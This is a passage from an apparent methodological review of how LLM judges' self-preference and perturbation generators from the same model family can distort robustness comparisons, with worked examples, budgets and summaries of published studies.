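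Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, and that excess varied widely between models. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, 0.3 points above the control. Qwen2.5-72B did so 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points above the control.

This control could also hide favoritism toward a family. The replacement answer had to be equally bad, but that alone doesn't rule out an answer from another model in the judge's family. If a Qwen judge favors all Qwen answers, subtracting its votes for another Qwen model removes part of that favoritism from the measurement.

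In another study, apparent self-preference almost disappeared. For *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The same models then rated all the selections on a 7-point scale without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher than other models' selections. After adjustment for the judges' severity and the quality of the selections, the average advantage was 0.181 points, and it fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

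Such judges are a problem for any method that estimates quality from other judges' ratings. A judge that rates everything a 5 will seem to favor its own work if the others rate that work a 4. The corrected lift in *Who Judges Matters* has the same weakness, because Gemma's judge mostly followed the order of the answers and so had little support to shift between families. But going by the reversal rates, this would account for only about 1 of the 6.7 points.

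The claim that the effect vanished applies only to the average across judges. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, the average was still 0.181 but no longer statistically significant, and the effect typically varied by 0.41 points between judges. Some judges may well favor their own selections while others mark them down.

Chae and colleagues take their result as evidence against the predictability explanation, because each model had recognizable preferences and its own selections should have been familiar to it. But the models chose among ready-made sentences, so no selection contained the judge's own phrasing. If judges favor familiar wording, the bonus should disappear in this setting.

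Newer models show a clear preference for their own answers when judging ordinary text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. All eight favored their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

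Without an answer key, this test can't distinguish favoritism from consistent standards. If a model's standard for a good answer includes listing side effects, it will list them in its own answers and give higher scores to answers that do the same. The distinction matters little for a robustness study, since either one raises the scores of the judge's own family.

The two studies also disagree about the effect of telling the judge who wrote an answer. Chae and colleagues found that judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as their own rather than another model's. Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions, when they attached the models' real names. Hiding the names is the safer choice, though it doesn't remove self-preference.

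None of these six studies measured whether a judge's bonus differs for answers to perturbed prompts, which is the most important question for a robustness study.

### What an evaluator can do

Checkable answers avoid the problem. A program that compares a number or a letter with an answer key doesn't favor any family's style, although it can still misread one family's format. But a study limited to such answers can't include advice, summaries or most other open-ended writing. A compromise is to give a judge the answer key and ask only whether the response matches it, as Hua and colleagues did. The judge's taste then has much less influence, and their two judges mostly gave nearly identical averages.

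Crossed judges suit open-ended tasks. Every judge grades every family's answers to both the clean and the perturbed prompts, and the researchers fill a judge-by-family matrix with the drops in score between the two, rather than the scores themselves. Both families might truly lose 10 points, for example, while each judge favors its own family.

| | Loss of family A | Loss of family B |
|---|---|---|
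| Judge from family A | 7.4 | 10 |
| Judge from family B | 10 | 7.4 |

With only the first judge, A looks more robust by 2.6 points. Averaging over both judges gives each family a loss of 8.7 points, which removes the false gap, although both losses are still too small. If one judge is more biased than the other, part of the gap will remain. A judge from a third family helps, provided it isn't closely related to either of the others through distillation.

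Two judges double the grading cost, and a balanced panel may be less accurate than its best member. In *CAREBench*, the panel matched human verdicts best when Claude had 70% of the weight, GPT 25% and Gemini 5%. Equal weights lowered agreement from 0.55 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The makeup of the panel can also change results. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with one judge from a candidate's family reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

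**A human-scored subset** is the only one of these options that can reveal an error all the judges share, but it has to be large. To tell whether a judge's bonus changes under perturbation, researchers have to compare its errors on each family's answers to clean and perturbed prompts, which makes four groups. If the judge and the human graders disagree on 5% of answers, 200 human grades per group give a standard error of about 3 points, which is more than the 2.6-point distortion in the example. Reducing the standard error to 1.3 points would take about 1,200 grades per group, or nearly 5,000 in total.

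Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach that combines many judge scores with a few human ones. They recommend drawing separate samples for human scoring from models inside and outside the judge's family. A robustness study should also sample answers to clean and perturbed prompts separately, since an average over both would hide a change in the judge's bonus for its own family.

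## When one model family writes the perturbed prompts

Subtracting the perturbed score from the clean one can cancel a judge's favoritism, but it usually can't cancel an advantage from the generator. In most benchmarks, people wrote the original questions and the generator wrote only the perturbed versions, so the advantage affects only the perturbed score.

Suppose every model in a study scores 80% on the original questions, and models unrelated to the generator fall to 72% on the paraphrases. If the generator's wording is easier for models from its own family and adds 3 points to their paraphrase scores, they fall only to 75%. Their measured loss is 5 points, although they would lose 8 on paraphrases from any other source. A gain that is small relative to their score therefore hides more than a third of their loss.

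The distortion can be larger if a model also wrote the original prompts. If a model from family A wrote the questions and a model from family B paraphrased them, the paraphrasing removes family A's advantage and gives one to family B. If each advantage is worth 3 points, this creates a false robustness gap of 6 points.

### How a generator can favor its relatives

**Familiar wording** is the most obvious route. For *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained two small models from scratch, one on English web text and the other on the same text after machine translation into Spanish and back. With the benchmarks' original wording, the first model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag. They then scored each answer option using whichever of several phrasings the model assigned the highest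 probability, a method they call ParaEval, and the differences became 0.1 and −1.3 points. So different training wording alone can probably produce a gap as large as many that robustness studies report. The effect may be smaller when models write their own answers, because this test compared the probabilities of fixed answer texts.

Perturbations that change a question's meaning can also favor models related to the generator. For example, a generator that tends to overlook small qualifiers might drop the word "usually" from a question whose answer depends on it. A related model that overlooks the same word would already get the original question wrong, so the change would not lower its score. A model that reads more carefully would get the original right and the perturbed version wrong.

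Filtering paraphrases can favor models from the same family as the filtering model, even if the wording is neutral. Suppose two models each answer 100 original questions correctly and each fail 8 of the 100 paraphrases, with 4 failures in common. If the researchers discard every paraphrase that the first model fails, assuming it is faulty, the first model shows no loss on the remaining 92. The second still fails 4 of them, a loss of 4.3 points.

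### Evidence that models do better on their own material

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks, including the answer keys, and then tested every model on every benchmark. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group to correct for differences in benchmark difficulty. A model's self-bias is this relative score on its own benchmark minus its relative score on a human-written one. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in math and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 7 and 4 percentage points if the reference group averages 70%.

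Yuan and colleagues also measured three possible sources of the advantage separately.

| What the model supplied | Math | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole benchmark | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Only the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only a paraphrase of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Most of the self-bias comes from wrong answer keys, because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test. A perturbation study that keeps the original key avoids this. The last row matches such a study, and its values amount to about 1.4 and 0.4 points at an average accuracy of 70%. The seven generators were also the reference group, so differences in their general robustness should roughly cancel in these averages. The smaller figure could easily be noise. Both figures are for models reading their own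 paraphrases, and other members of the family may benefit less.

In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and a Claude Opus model each wrote 200 texts per language in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. An automatic quality metric then ranked the three translations of each text. Every model ranked better on its own texts than on the other models' texts, by 0.12 places for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT and 0.09 for Claude.

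Familiar wording is a plausible reason for the self-bias, since each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. Xu and colleagues also found that a text was easier to translate when the model wrote it together with its English translation, as if the model had avoided what it couldn't translate. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the average error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. But this doesn't seem to explain the self-bias. In the two languages where Xu and colleagues tried both methods, with each model also acting as judge, the average self-bias was 0.42 places when models wrote the translation too and 0.44 when they wrote only the text.

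I expect a smaller effect from English paraphrases. Xu and colleagues saw less self-bias when the models wrote in English, and they attribute part of the bias to repetitive writing in languages the models know poorly. A generator that rewords a question written by a person also has much less freedom than one that writes a new text.

### When the same family also judges

Xu and colleagues also tested models as judges and in both roles at once. They describe the two biases as additive and say that combining them amplifies the effect. The table gives each model's advantage, measured in places, with the sum of the two single-role advantages for comparison.

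| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Judges the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| *Sum of the two* | *0.43* | *0.68* | *0.40* |
| Does both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

All three models gained more from both writing and judging than from writing alone. Only Claude's combined advantage exceeds the sum of its two separate advantages. For Gemini and GPT, the combined advantage is smaller than the advantage from judging alone. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the judging test used human-written texts. The ranking also has only three places, so a model already near the top has little room to rise.

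In a robustness study, there is a simple reason why the two biases might not add up. Take the generator's relatives from the first example, whose true loss of 8 points appears as 5, and add a judge from the same family that passes three in ten of their wrong answers. Their clean score rises from 80% to 86% and their perturbed score from 75% to 82.5%, so the measured loss is 3.5 points:

$$(1 - 0.3) \times (8 - 3) = 3.5$$

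The generator alone would hide 3 points of the loss and the judge alone 2.4. Together they hide 4.5 points, which is less than the sum of 5.4 but still more than half of the true loss. Replacing only one of the two models would leave a substantial false gap.

### Studies that found no family advantage

Three studies report that the choice of generator made little difference. None of them tested quite what a robustness study needs to know.

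In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) built CAB, a benchmark of 407 questions designed to make models treat people differently by sex, race or religion. They refined the questions against six target models from different developers and kept those that drew biased answers. They then tested nine other models, which were no more likely to give highly biased answers to questions refined against a model from their own family than to other questions.

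However, GPT-5-mini wrote all of the questions. The study varied the model whose answers decided which questions were kept, so the result is evidence about filtering and can't show whether GPT-5-mini's wording suited GPT-5. The lack of a significant difference is reassuring about filtering, but it doesn't rule out a small difference, because there are only about 68 questions for each of the six target models.

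In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026) varied which model family wrote the problems. In their ATAD benchmark, models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama families each wrote 700 problems, such as finding the sentence that doesn't belong in a paragraph. Twelve models attempted all the problems. For each generator, the Bias Index is the average accuracy of models from its family minus the average accuracy of all other models on the same problems. The published values are close to zero, and Yoa and colleagues conclude that no family has an advantage on its own problems.

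This index mixes the same-family effect with the strength of the models. A weak model does badly on every family's problems, which lowers the index for its own family. Calculating the index from the accuracies in the paper gives the published values to within about 0.01 if we leave out five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. Including all twelve gives very different values.

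| Generator's family | Published index | Index with all twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.5 | +13.9 |
| Gemini | −0.2 | −4.8 |
| Claude | +2.0 | −9.1 |
| Llama | −0.6 | +4.3 |

Claude's swing comes mostly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which averaged only 19.5% across the four sets. Neither column measures generator bias well.

A better analysis compares each target's scores across generators and adjusts for differences in how hard the generators' problems are. On the final problems, models then score about 1.1 points higher on their own family's problems than their averages predict, but without Llama 3.1 8B the figure is −0.1. Yoa and colleagues also published scores on the first drafts of the problems, before the models made them harder. On those drafts, the advantage averages 0.7 points and ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 across the four families. This is small, but about what one would expect from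 the paraphrase row in Yuan and colleagues' results.

ATAD's filter may explain why the advantage is less regular on the final problems. After each draft, a copy of the generator tried to solve the problem. If it succeeded, the generator wrote a harder version, and if it failed, the problem went into the benchmark. The filter therefore selected against the generator's own model. In a variant with mixed roles, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the problems, GPT-4o approved them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the solver. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 54.6% on this version, against an average of 58.9% on the single-model versions. That was the largest fall among the seven models listed, while GPT-4o had the largest rise, of 1.6 points. This single comparison is consistent with the idea that a filter lowers the score of the model whose failures it selects.

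Janeiro and colleagues measured the gap between models trained on English text and models trained on a Spanish translation of it. They repeated the experiment with paraphrases by Claude, GPT and Gemini and concluded that ParaEval doesn't depend on the paraphraser. All three paraphrasers reduced the gap to well under 1 point on the ARC and MMLU questions. But the choice of paraphraser clearly mattered on HellaSwag, where the gap between the largest models was 1.6 points with the original wording, 0.5 with Claude's paraphrases, 1.4 with GPT's and 1.5 with Gemini's.

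The experiment also provides little evidence about same-family effects. The generators paraphrased only the answer options, not the questions, and Janeiro and colleagues had trained the main test models themselves, so none was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The Spanish model had the closest link to a generator's family, because it was trained on text that an open-weight GPT model had translated, but GPT's paraphrases didn't consistently favor it.

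### Crossing generators with targets

In the most informative design, every generator rewrites every question and every target model answers every version. Suppose family A loses 6 points and family B loses 8 on paraphrases by an unrelated model. Suppose also that B's generator writes harsher paraphrases, which lower every model's score by 2 more points, and that each family gains 3 points on its own generator's wording.

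| Paraphrases by | Loss of family A | Loss of family B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| B's model | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **7.5** | **2** |

A study with only one generator would find either that A is far more robust or that B is slightly more robust. Averaging over both generators gives the true gap of 2 points.

To estimate the same-family effect, researchers should compare generators on the same target, much as they compare judges on the same candidate to calculate the corrected lift. A loses 5 points less with its own generator than with B's, and B loses 1 point less with its own than with A's. The difference in harshness between the generators raises the first figure by 2 points and lowers the second by 2, so averaging the two cancels it and gives a same-family effect of 3 points.

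Using one generator from each family gives the true gap only if both families gain equally from their own generator's wording. If the true gap were 2 points, B's paraphrases were harsher by 2, and A gained 4 points on its own generator's wording while B gained 2, A would lose 2 points on its own generator's paraphrases and 8 on B's, and B would lose 8 on both. The average gap would then be 3 points instead of 2. The same four losses would appear if the true gap were 3 points, both families gained 3 on their own wording, and B's paraphrases were harsher by 3. These losses alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A third generator, unrelated to either family, could do so because the gap on its paraphrases would be the true gap.

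Testing only two generators can also make the choice of generator look less important than it is. In one test on HellaSwag, Janeiro and colleagues reworded only the correct answers, choosing the version to which the model assigned the highest probability. Their largest English model scored 54.6% with the original wording, 60.5% with Claude's versions, 59.3% with Gemini's and 69.2% with GPT's. A test using only Claude and Gemini would have shown a difference of just 1.2 percentage points between generators.

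Adding generators reduces self-bias more than adding questions does. When Yuan and colleagues combined questions from three generators in equal shares, a self-bias of 0.031 remained, and with seven generators it fell to 0.008. Quadrupling the number of questions left the self-bias almost unchanged, at about 0.021.

### Exclusion, scripts and human checks

A simpler remedy is to exclude the generator's model family from the comparison, as in the open-ended tests by Zhuo and colleagues, which used GPT-4 as the generator and included no GPT models as targets. This removes the obvious conflict, but if a target was trained on GPT outputs, GPT's wording may still resemble its training data.

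In a crossed design, deleting only the cells where generator and target are related can distort the gap between families, because the remaining cells compare them on paraphrases of different harshness. In the table above, A would lose 8 points on B's paraphrases and B would lose 8 on A's, so the true gap of 2 points would disappear. Researchers need at least one generator that both families share, and the analysis has to include a constant for each generator.

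Perturbations that no language model wrote are a useful control. A script can add typos, change spacing or reorder the answer options without favoring any family's style. But a family that handles typos well may still handle paraphrases badly, so a gap that appears only with paraphrases isn't proof of generator bias. The comparison is more informative when the script and the generator make the same kind of change, such as replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list.

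In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) similarly limited what the generator could change. Their AUGMENT framework specifies one kind of change at a time: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, or African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the versions, and people checked whether 4,452 of them followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. The quality varied even with these explicit rules.

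Chataigner and colleagues then built automatic filters and compared them with the human verdicts. Among the versions that passed the filter, people had approved 93% of the formal ones, 67% of those with synonyms, and 43% of those with a change of voice. A study that relied on the filter for changes of voice would therefore test its models mostly on faulty prompts. One part of the filter measures how predictable the new wording is to a language model, which could favor wording typical of that model's family.

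When no version passes the filter, AUGMENT keeps the original sentence. This is reasonable for an audit, but it reduces the measured loss. If 30% of the "perturbed" prompts are unchanged, a loss of 8 points appears as 5.6. Studies that do this should report how many prompts each generator changed.

Human checks also need a large enough sample. Janeiro and colleagues had fluent speakers among the authors check 20 paraphrases in each language and reported one failure, in English. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. Checkers shouldn't know which model wrote the paraphrases, and researchers should remove faulty items for all targets before looking at the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to scrutinize only the paraphrases that hurt a favored model.

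### A budget for crossing both roles

A study might use 500 open-ended questions and test three target models from each of two families. Three generators, one from each target family and one from neither, each rewrite every question, and a script produces a fourth version.

| Work | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by models | 3 × 500 | 1,500 |
| Answers by targets | 6 × 500 × 5 versions | 15,000 |
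| Verdicts by an unrelated judge | all answers | 15,000 |
| Verdicts by one judge from each target family | 2 × 6 × 200 × 5 versions | 12,000 |
| Human checks of meaning | 3 × 200 | 600 |

Fully crossing the generators requires relatively few paraphrases, since each generator writes a version once and all six targets use it. Most of the work is in collecting answers, because each extra generator adds 3,000. Assigning each question to one generator at random would reduce the number of answers to 9,000, but the estimates of generator effects would be less precise because they would come from different questions.

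Generators that search for difficult prompts can cost more to run than generators that only paraphrase. Staab and colleagues spent about $150 per attribute to create CAB's questions, while evaluating one more model cost about $8 per attribute. Repeating such a search with several generators could cost more than the rest of the study.

The judges from the two target families grade only 200 of the questions, which reduces the number of verdicts from 45,000 to 27,000. If two judges disagree at random on a tenth of the answers, the effect of switching judges on one family's loss has a standard error of about 1.4 points. That is precise enough to detect a large judge bias but not a one-point bias. If the choice of judge appears to matter on this subset, these judges should grade the remaining questions as well. A study with checkable answers could spend the judging budget on a fourth generator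 or more targets.

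## What published studies show about family and capability

None of the studies below crossed several generators with several judges, and most tested only one or two models per family. But many published tables of per-model results, which often allow a better comparison of families than the papers themselves make.

### Easy tasks and capable models

The main evidence that capability drives robustness comes from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, ranging in difficulty from IMDB's film reviews to GPQA. They gave every model 100 questions from each dataset, with each question in 24 versions that combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperature settings and three levels of noise (none, unusual characters in place of spaces, or random text at both ends). They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all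 24 times. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

The reported 92.4% pools easy datasets with hard ones, but comparing families means comparing different models on the same dataset. In the published scores, differences between datasets make up 87% of the variance in performance. If all nine models were equally robust on any given dataset, and robustness rose from dataset to dataset in line with the average score, performance would still explain 87% of the variance in robustness, even though the choice of model had no effect. The reported figure is not much higher, so it is mainly evidence that models answer easy questions consistently.

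Models with similar scores on a dataset can differ considerably in robustness. All nine models scored between 95% and 97% on IMDB, but their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. The clearest example is a pair of open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. On MMLU, their scores differed by 6 points and their robustness by 40%, while the line fitted to all the data would predict a robustness difference of about 6 points.

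Neither family nor performance can explain the BoolQ gap, since the two models have the same developer and almost the same score. Their difference in size may matter, and random sampling may too. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran each version only once, half of them at a temperature of 0.6, and a model that gives varying answers to identical prompts would also fail to give the same answer 24 times.

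The same paper includes results for 14 models on two datasets from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which allows a test of capability within one task. On WikiTableQuestions, where most models score above 80%, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98, but it falls to 0.73 without three weak Mistral models. On the harder FinQA, the correlation is −0.11, but it rises to 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4% accuracy and the highest robustness. More capable models therefore tend to be more robust on the same task, at least once they can do it. Part of this correlation results from how ToRR calculates robustness, which is based on the range of a model's scores on each question.

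The three Mistral models also allow a rough test for a family effect. On WikiTableQuestions, all three are 10 to 14 points less robust than a line fitted to the other models predicts. On FinQA, they are 3 to 13 points more robust than predicted by a similar line, again fitted without Llama 3.1 8B. Both lines are extended well below the scores of most other models, so the sizes of these gaps are unreliable. Still, if Mistral's models were generally fragile, they should have been less robust than predicted on both tasks. The reversal is more likely due to weak models often failing every version of a hard question, which ToRR counts as robust.

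Pairs of models with equal or nearly equal scores give mixed results too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43% on FinQA, and their robustness was 56% and 57%. On WikiTableQuestions, Qwen2 72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 86% and 85%, but their robustness was 75% and 61%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest robustness on that dataset, at 80%, so Haiku's lower figure doesn't suggest a weakness shared by Claude models.

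Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left proprietary models out of their own experiments because of the cost. They tested only one model from each of four of the six families, so those experiments provide little evidence about families.

### Models with equal scores on one task

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) has a better set of matched models. It tested 23 models, with several sizes in most families, on MMLU, the reading test SQuAD, and AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote every item twice, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by changing the grammar, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average and the grammatical changes by 1.6.

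Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust. On MMLU, model size correlated at 0.84 with the loss from synonyms, so larger models tended to lose more. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the correlations were −0.47 and −0.67, so larger models tended to lose less.

Much of the MMLU correlation between clean score and loss comes from models that had little accuracy to lose. Gemma 3 270M scored 13% on the original questions and Llama 3.2 1B scored 26%, while guessing gives 25%. Both lost less than one point. Among the 15 models with clean scores above 65%, the correlation is only 0.05, and all the losses are between 7.8 and 10.2 points.

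Those 15 models each lost between 10% and 15% of their right answers, as one would expect if the synonyms had spoiled a fixed share of the questions. The published example suggests that this happened at least sometimes. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the right answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", although Llama's instructions were to keep technical terms. The new wording might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate.

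The families overlap in capability, so their models can be compared at nearly equal clean scores. The table shows how much MMLU scores drop when words are replaced with synonyms.

| Clean score | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 57–58% | Gemma 3 4B 5.7, Llama 3.2 3B 7.0 |
| 70–71% | GPT-4.1 Nano 7.8, Gemma 3 12B 8.7, GPT-5 Nano 10.2 |
| 77% | Qwen3 30B 8.4, Mistral Small 9.3, Gemma 3 27B 9.5 |
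| 80–81% | GPT-4.1 Mini 8.3, Llama 3.3 70B 9.3, GPT-5 Mini 9.3, Mistral Large 9.4 |
| 85–86% | Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.8, Qwen3 235B 9.4, GPT-OSS 120B 9.7 |

The largest difference in any row, 2.4 points, is between two OpenAI models. Models from different developers are mostly within about a point of each other. This test uses almost 16,000 MMLU questions, so the sampling error of each loss is probably under half a point. Any adjusted family gap here is small.

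Llama 3.3 70B generated the synonyms and was also one of the tested models. Its score fell about as much as those of other models with the same clean score, which is weak evidence against generator bias. The bias could still exist, because Llama's score might have fallen more than the others' on synonyms from a different model.

### When the instruction moves

Equally capable models can differ far more under other perturbations. In their audit of small models, Karmakar and Chatterjee tested placing the instruction before the text instead of next to the question. On SST-2, where models classify sentences as positive or negative, four models had similar clean scores, but their scores fell by very different amounts after this change.

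| Model | Instruction next to the question | Instruction moved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92.1% | 86.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.3% | 48.8% | 43.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7% | 83.2% | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.4% | 43.4% | 45.0 |

Capability on the task cannot explain these gaps. Gemma and Mistral fell below the 50% expected from guessing, so they probably often failed to produce a usable label. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a short sentence as text to continue when it is separated from its instruction, but they did not test this.

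Qwen can't be called a robust family on this evidence, because Qwen 2.5 3B was steady on one classification test but not on another. Across four prompt versions, the gap between its best and worst accuracy on SST-2 was only 2.8 points, the smallest of ten models. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news item, its gap was 61 points, the second largest.

A family's average gap also depends on which models are counted in it. The least stable model on SST-2 was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with a gap of 91.6 points. Counting it as a Qwen model would raise that family's average gap from 6 to 35 points. The model's large gap may be due to the scoring, because the test cut off answers after 32 tokens and a reasoning model can easily use those up before it gives a label.

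Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relationship between model size and these gaps. Rank correlations across the ten models ranged from −0.24 on AG News to 0.47 on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and none was statistically significant. But with ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, only a strong relationship could have been significant.

### Size within one series

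*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* covers 50 models, far more than the other studies, and finds that sensitivity falls with size within a series. It also measures sensitivity differently. The method hides combinations of words in a question and records how each combination affects the log-odds of the right answer. It then changes minor formatting in the prompt, such as letter case or separators, and measures how much those effects change.

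The resulting score can range from 0 to 2. The lowest was 1.27, for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the highest was 1.75, for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so the effects changed a great deal even in the steadiest model. Models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers, but internal changes often left the answer the same. A larger model could therefore look much more stable on this measure while its accuracy under rewording improved only slightly.

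No family was ahead throughout. The sample included 25 Qwen models but only 4 from Mistral and 2 from InternLM, and a family's average depends on which models it includes. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models from the same family, even when the numbers of active parameters were similar. A family with many mixture-of-experts models could therefore have a higher average sensitivity even if its training didn't differ in any other way.

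Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity in every model tested, and the first example accounted for most of the reduction. Giving examples to one family but not another would therefore create a gap by itself, which is an easy mistake to make when combining published results.

Studies from 2024 already disagreed about whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024), which presents an index of prompt sensitivity, found that adding parameters did not necessarily reduce sensitivity, while adding even one worked example usually did. *ProSA* (Zhuo and colleagues, 2024) found little difference between sizes of Qwen1.5.

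These results are easier to reconcile if size matters mainly because it affects how well a model can do the task. Size is a better guide to that ability within a series than across developers. The Qwen1.5 finding doesn't fit this explanation well, since those models belong to one series.

### A large family effect on repeated answers

The most striking evidence that family matters to robustness is in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. The study asked 15 models from six families to play 100 characters and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each model played every character and rated each statement ten times in that role. Family explained 96.3% of the variance in log robustness, with a permutation p-value below 0.00002.

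Robustness in this study means the stability of the ratings across those ten runs, calculated as the inverse of their average standard deviation. Because the prompts were identical, the study measured the models' noise floors.

If nine of ten ratings agree and the other is one point off, the standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.31, about what it would average if one of the ten ratings were a point off on every statement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.009, as if this happened on about one statement in 34 and all ten ratings agreed on the rest.

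| Family | Robustness of its models |
|---|---|
| Claude | 92, 108 |
| Gemini | 10, 28 |
| GPT | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Llama | 4.4, 4.6 |
| DeepSeek | 3.3, 4.1 |
| Grok | 3.3, 3.3 |

Capability is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. The persona study did not measure capability, so the only guide to it is the order of model sizes within each series, and larger models were not consistently more robust. GPT-4.1 was slightly more robust than its Nano version, but GPT-4o was less robust than GPT-4o Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was only about a third as robust as Flash Lite. All of these within-family differences are much smaller than Claude's lead.

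The size of that lead depends on the temperature. All models ran at 0.1, close to zero, where sampling stops being random. In a check of the five GPT models, both robustness and the differences between models rose rapidly as the temperature fell. The ratio of 33 between the steadiest and the least steady model is therefore specific to that setting. Post-training is the main cause according to the study, but the way each company runs its models and hidden reasoning before the rating may also contribute.

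The same data include a measure of how much the ratings change from one character to another. Family explained 53.9% of the variance in this measure (p = 0.137), or about 28% after the correction for chance described earlier. The two Claude models had the sixth and seventh smallest changes of the 15 models. Across all models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03.

A model's steadiness on identical prompts did not predict how it would respond to a changed one. Assigning a new character is also not strictly a prompt perturbation, because a soldier and a monk should rate some statements differently, and a model that never changed its ratings would be playing its roles badly. The persona study interprets the weaker result as showing no family dependence and suggests that pre-training determines this trait. But a p-value of 0.137 with 15 models can't establish that, because a moderate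 family effect could easily have gone undetected.

### When subtracting the clean score reverses the ranking

The ranking of two families can also depend on whether researchers subtract the clean result. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with two small Qwen2.5 models. They measured how well each model predicts a text by its average negative log-probability per token, where higher values are worse.

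GPT-2 was worse than Qwen by 0.592 on clean text and by 0.438 when 5% of the tokens were replaced at random. Someone who looked only at the results on perturbed text would conclude that GPT-2 is less robust to noise, although its predictions deteriorated by 0.154 less than Qwen's.

| Perturbation | Extra deterioration of GPT-2 at 5% | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.15 | −0.86 | −1.30 |
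| Typos | 0.10 | −0.52 | −0.82 |
| Synonyms | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Negative values mean that GPT-2 deteriorated less than Qwen. GPT-2 deteriorated less under random tokens at every rate, but more under shuffling. With typos, which family deteriorated more depended on the number of typos. The families hardly differed with synonyms, the only one of these changes that mostly keeps the meaning.

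Chan and colleagues rightly decline to rank the families. GPT-2 and Qwen divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not quite comparable, and the two groups contain different mixes of model sizes. Measures of this kind also have something like a floor effect, because a weaker model has less predictive skill to lose to noise. It can therefore deteriorate less without being more robust in any useful sense.

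### Agents and a general capability index

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models from seven developers as agents and compared their performance losses under perturbation with a general capability index. The models worked on 25 tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark, which covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from the Toolathlon benchmark, which covers long tasks across software applications. Each task had 12 perturbed versions, made by removing information from, adding irrelevant material to, or introducing an error into one of four parts of the input: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools.

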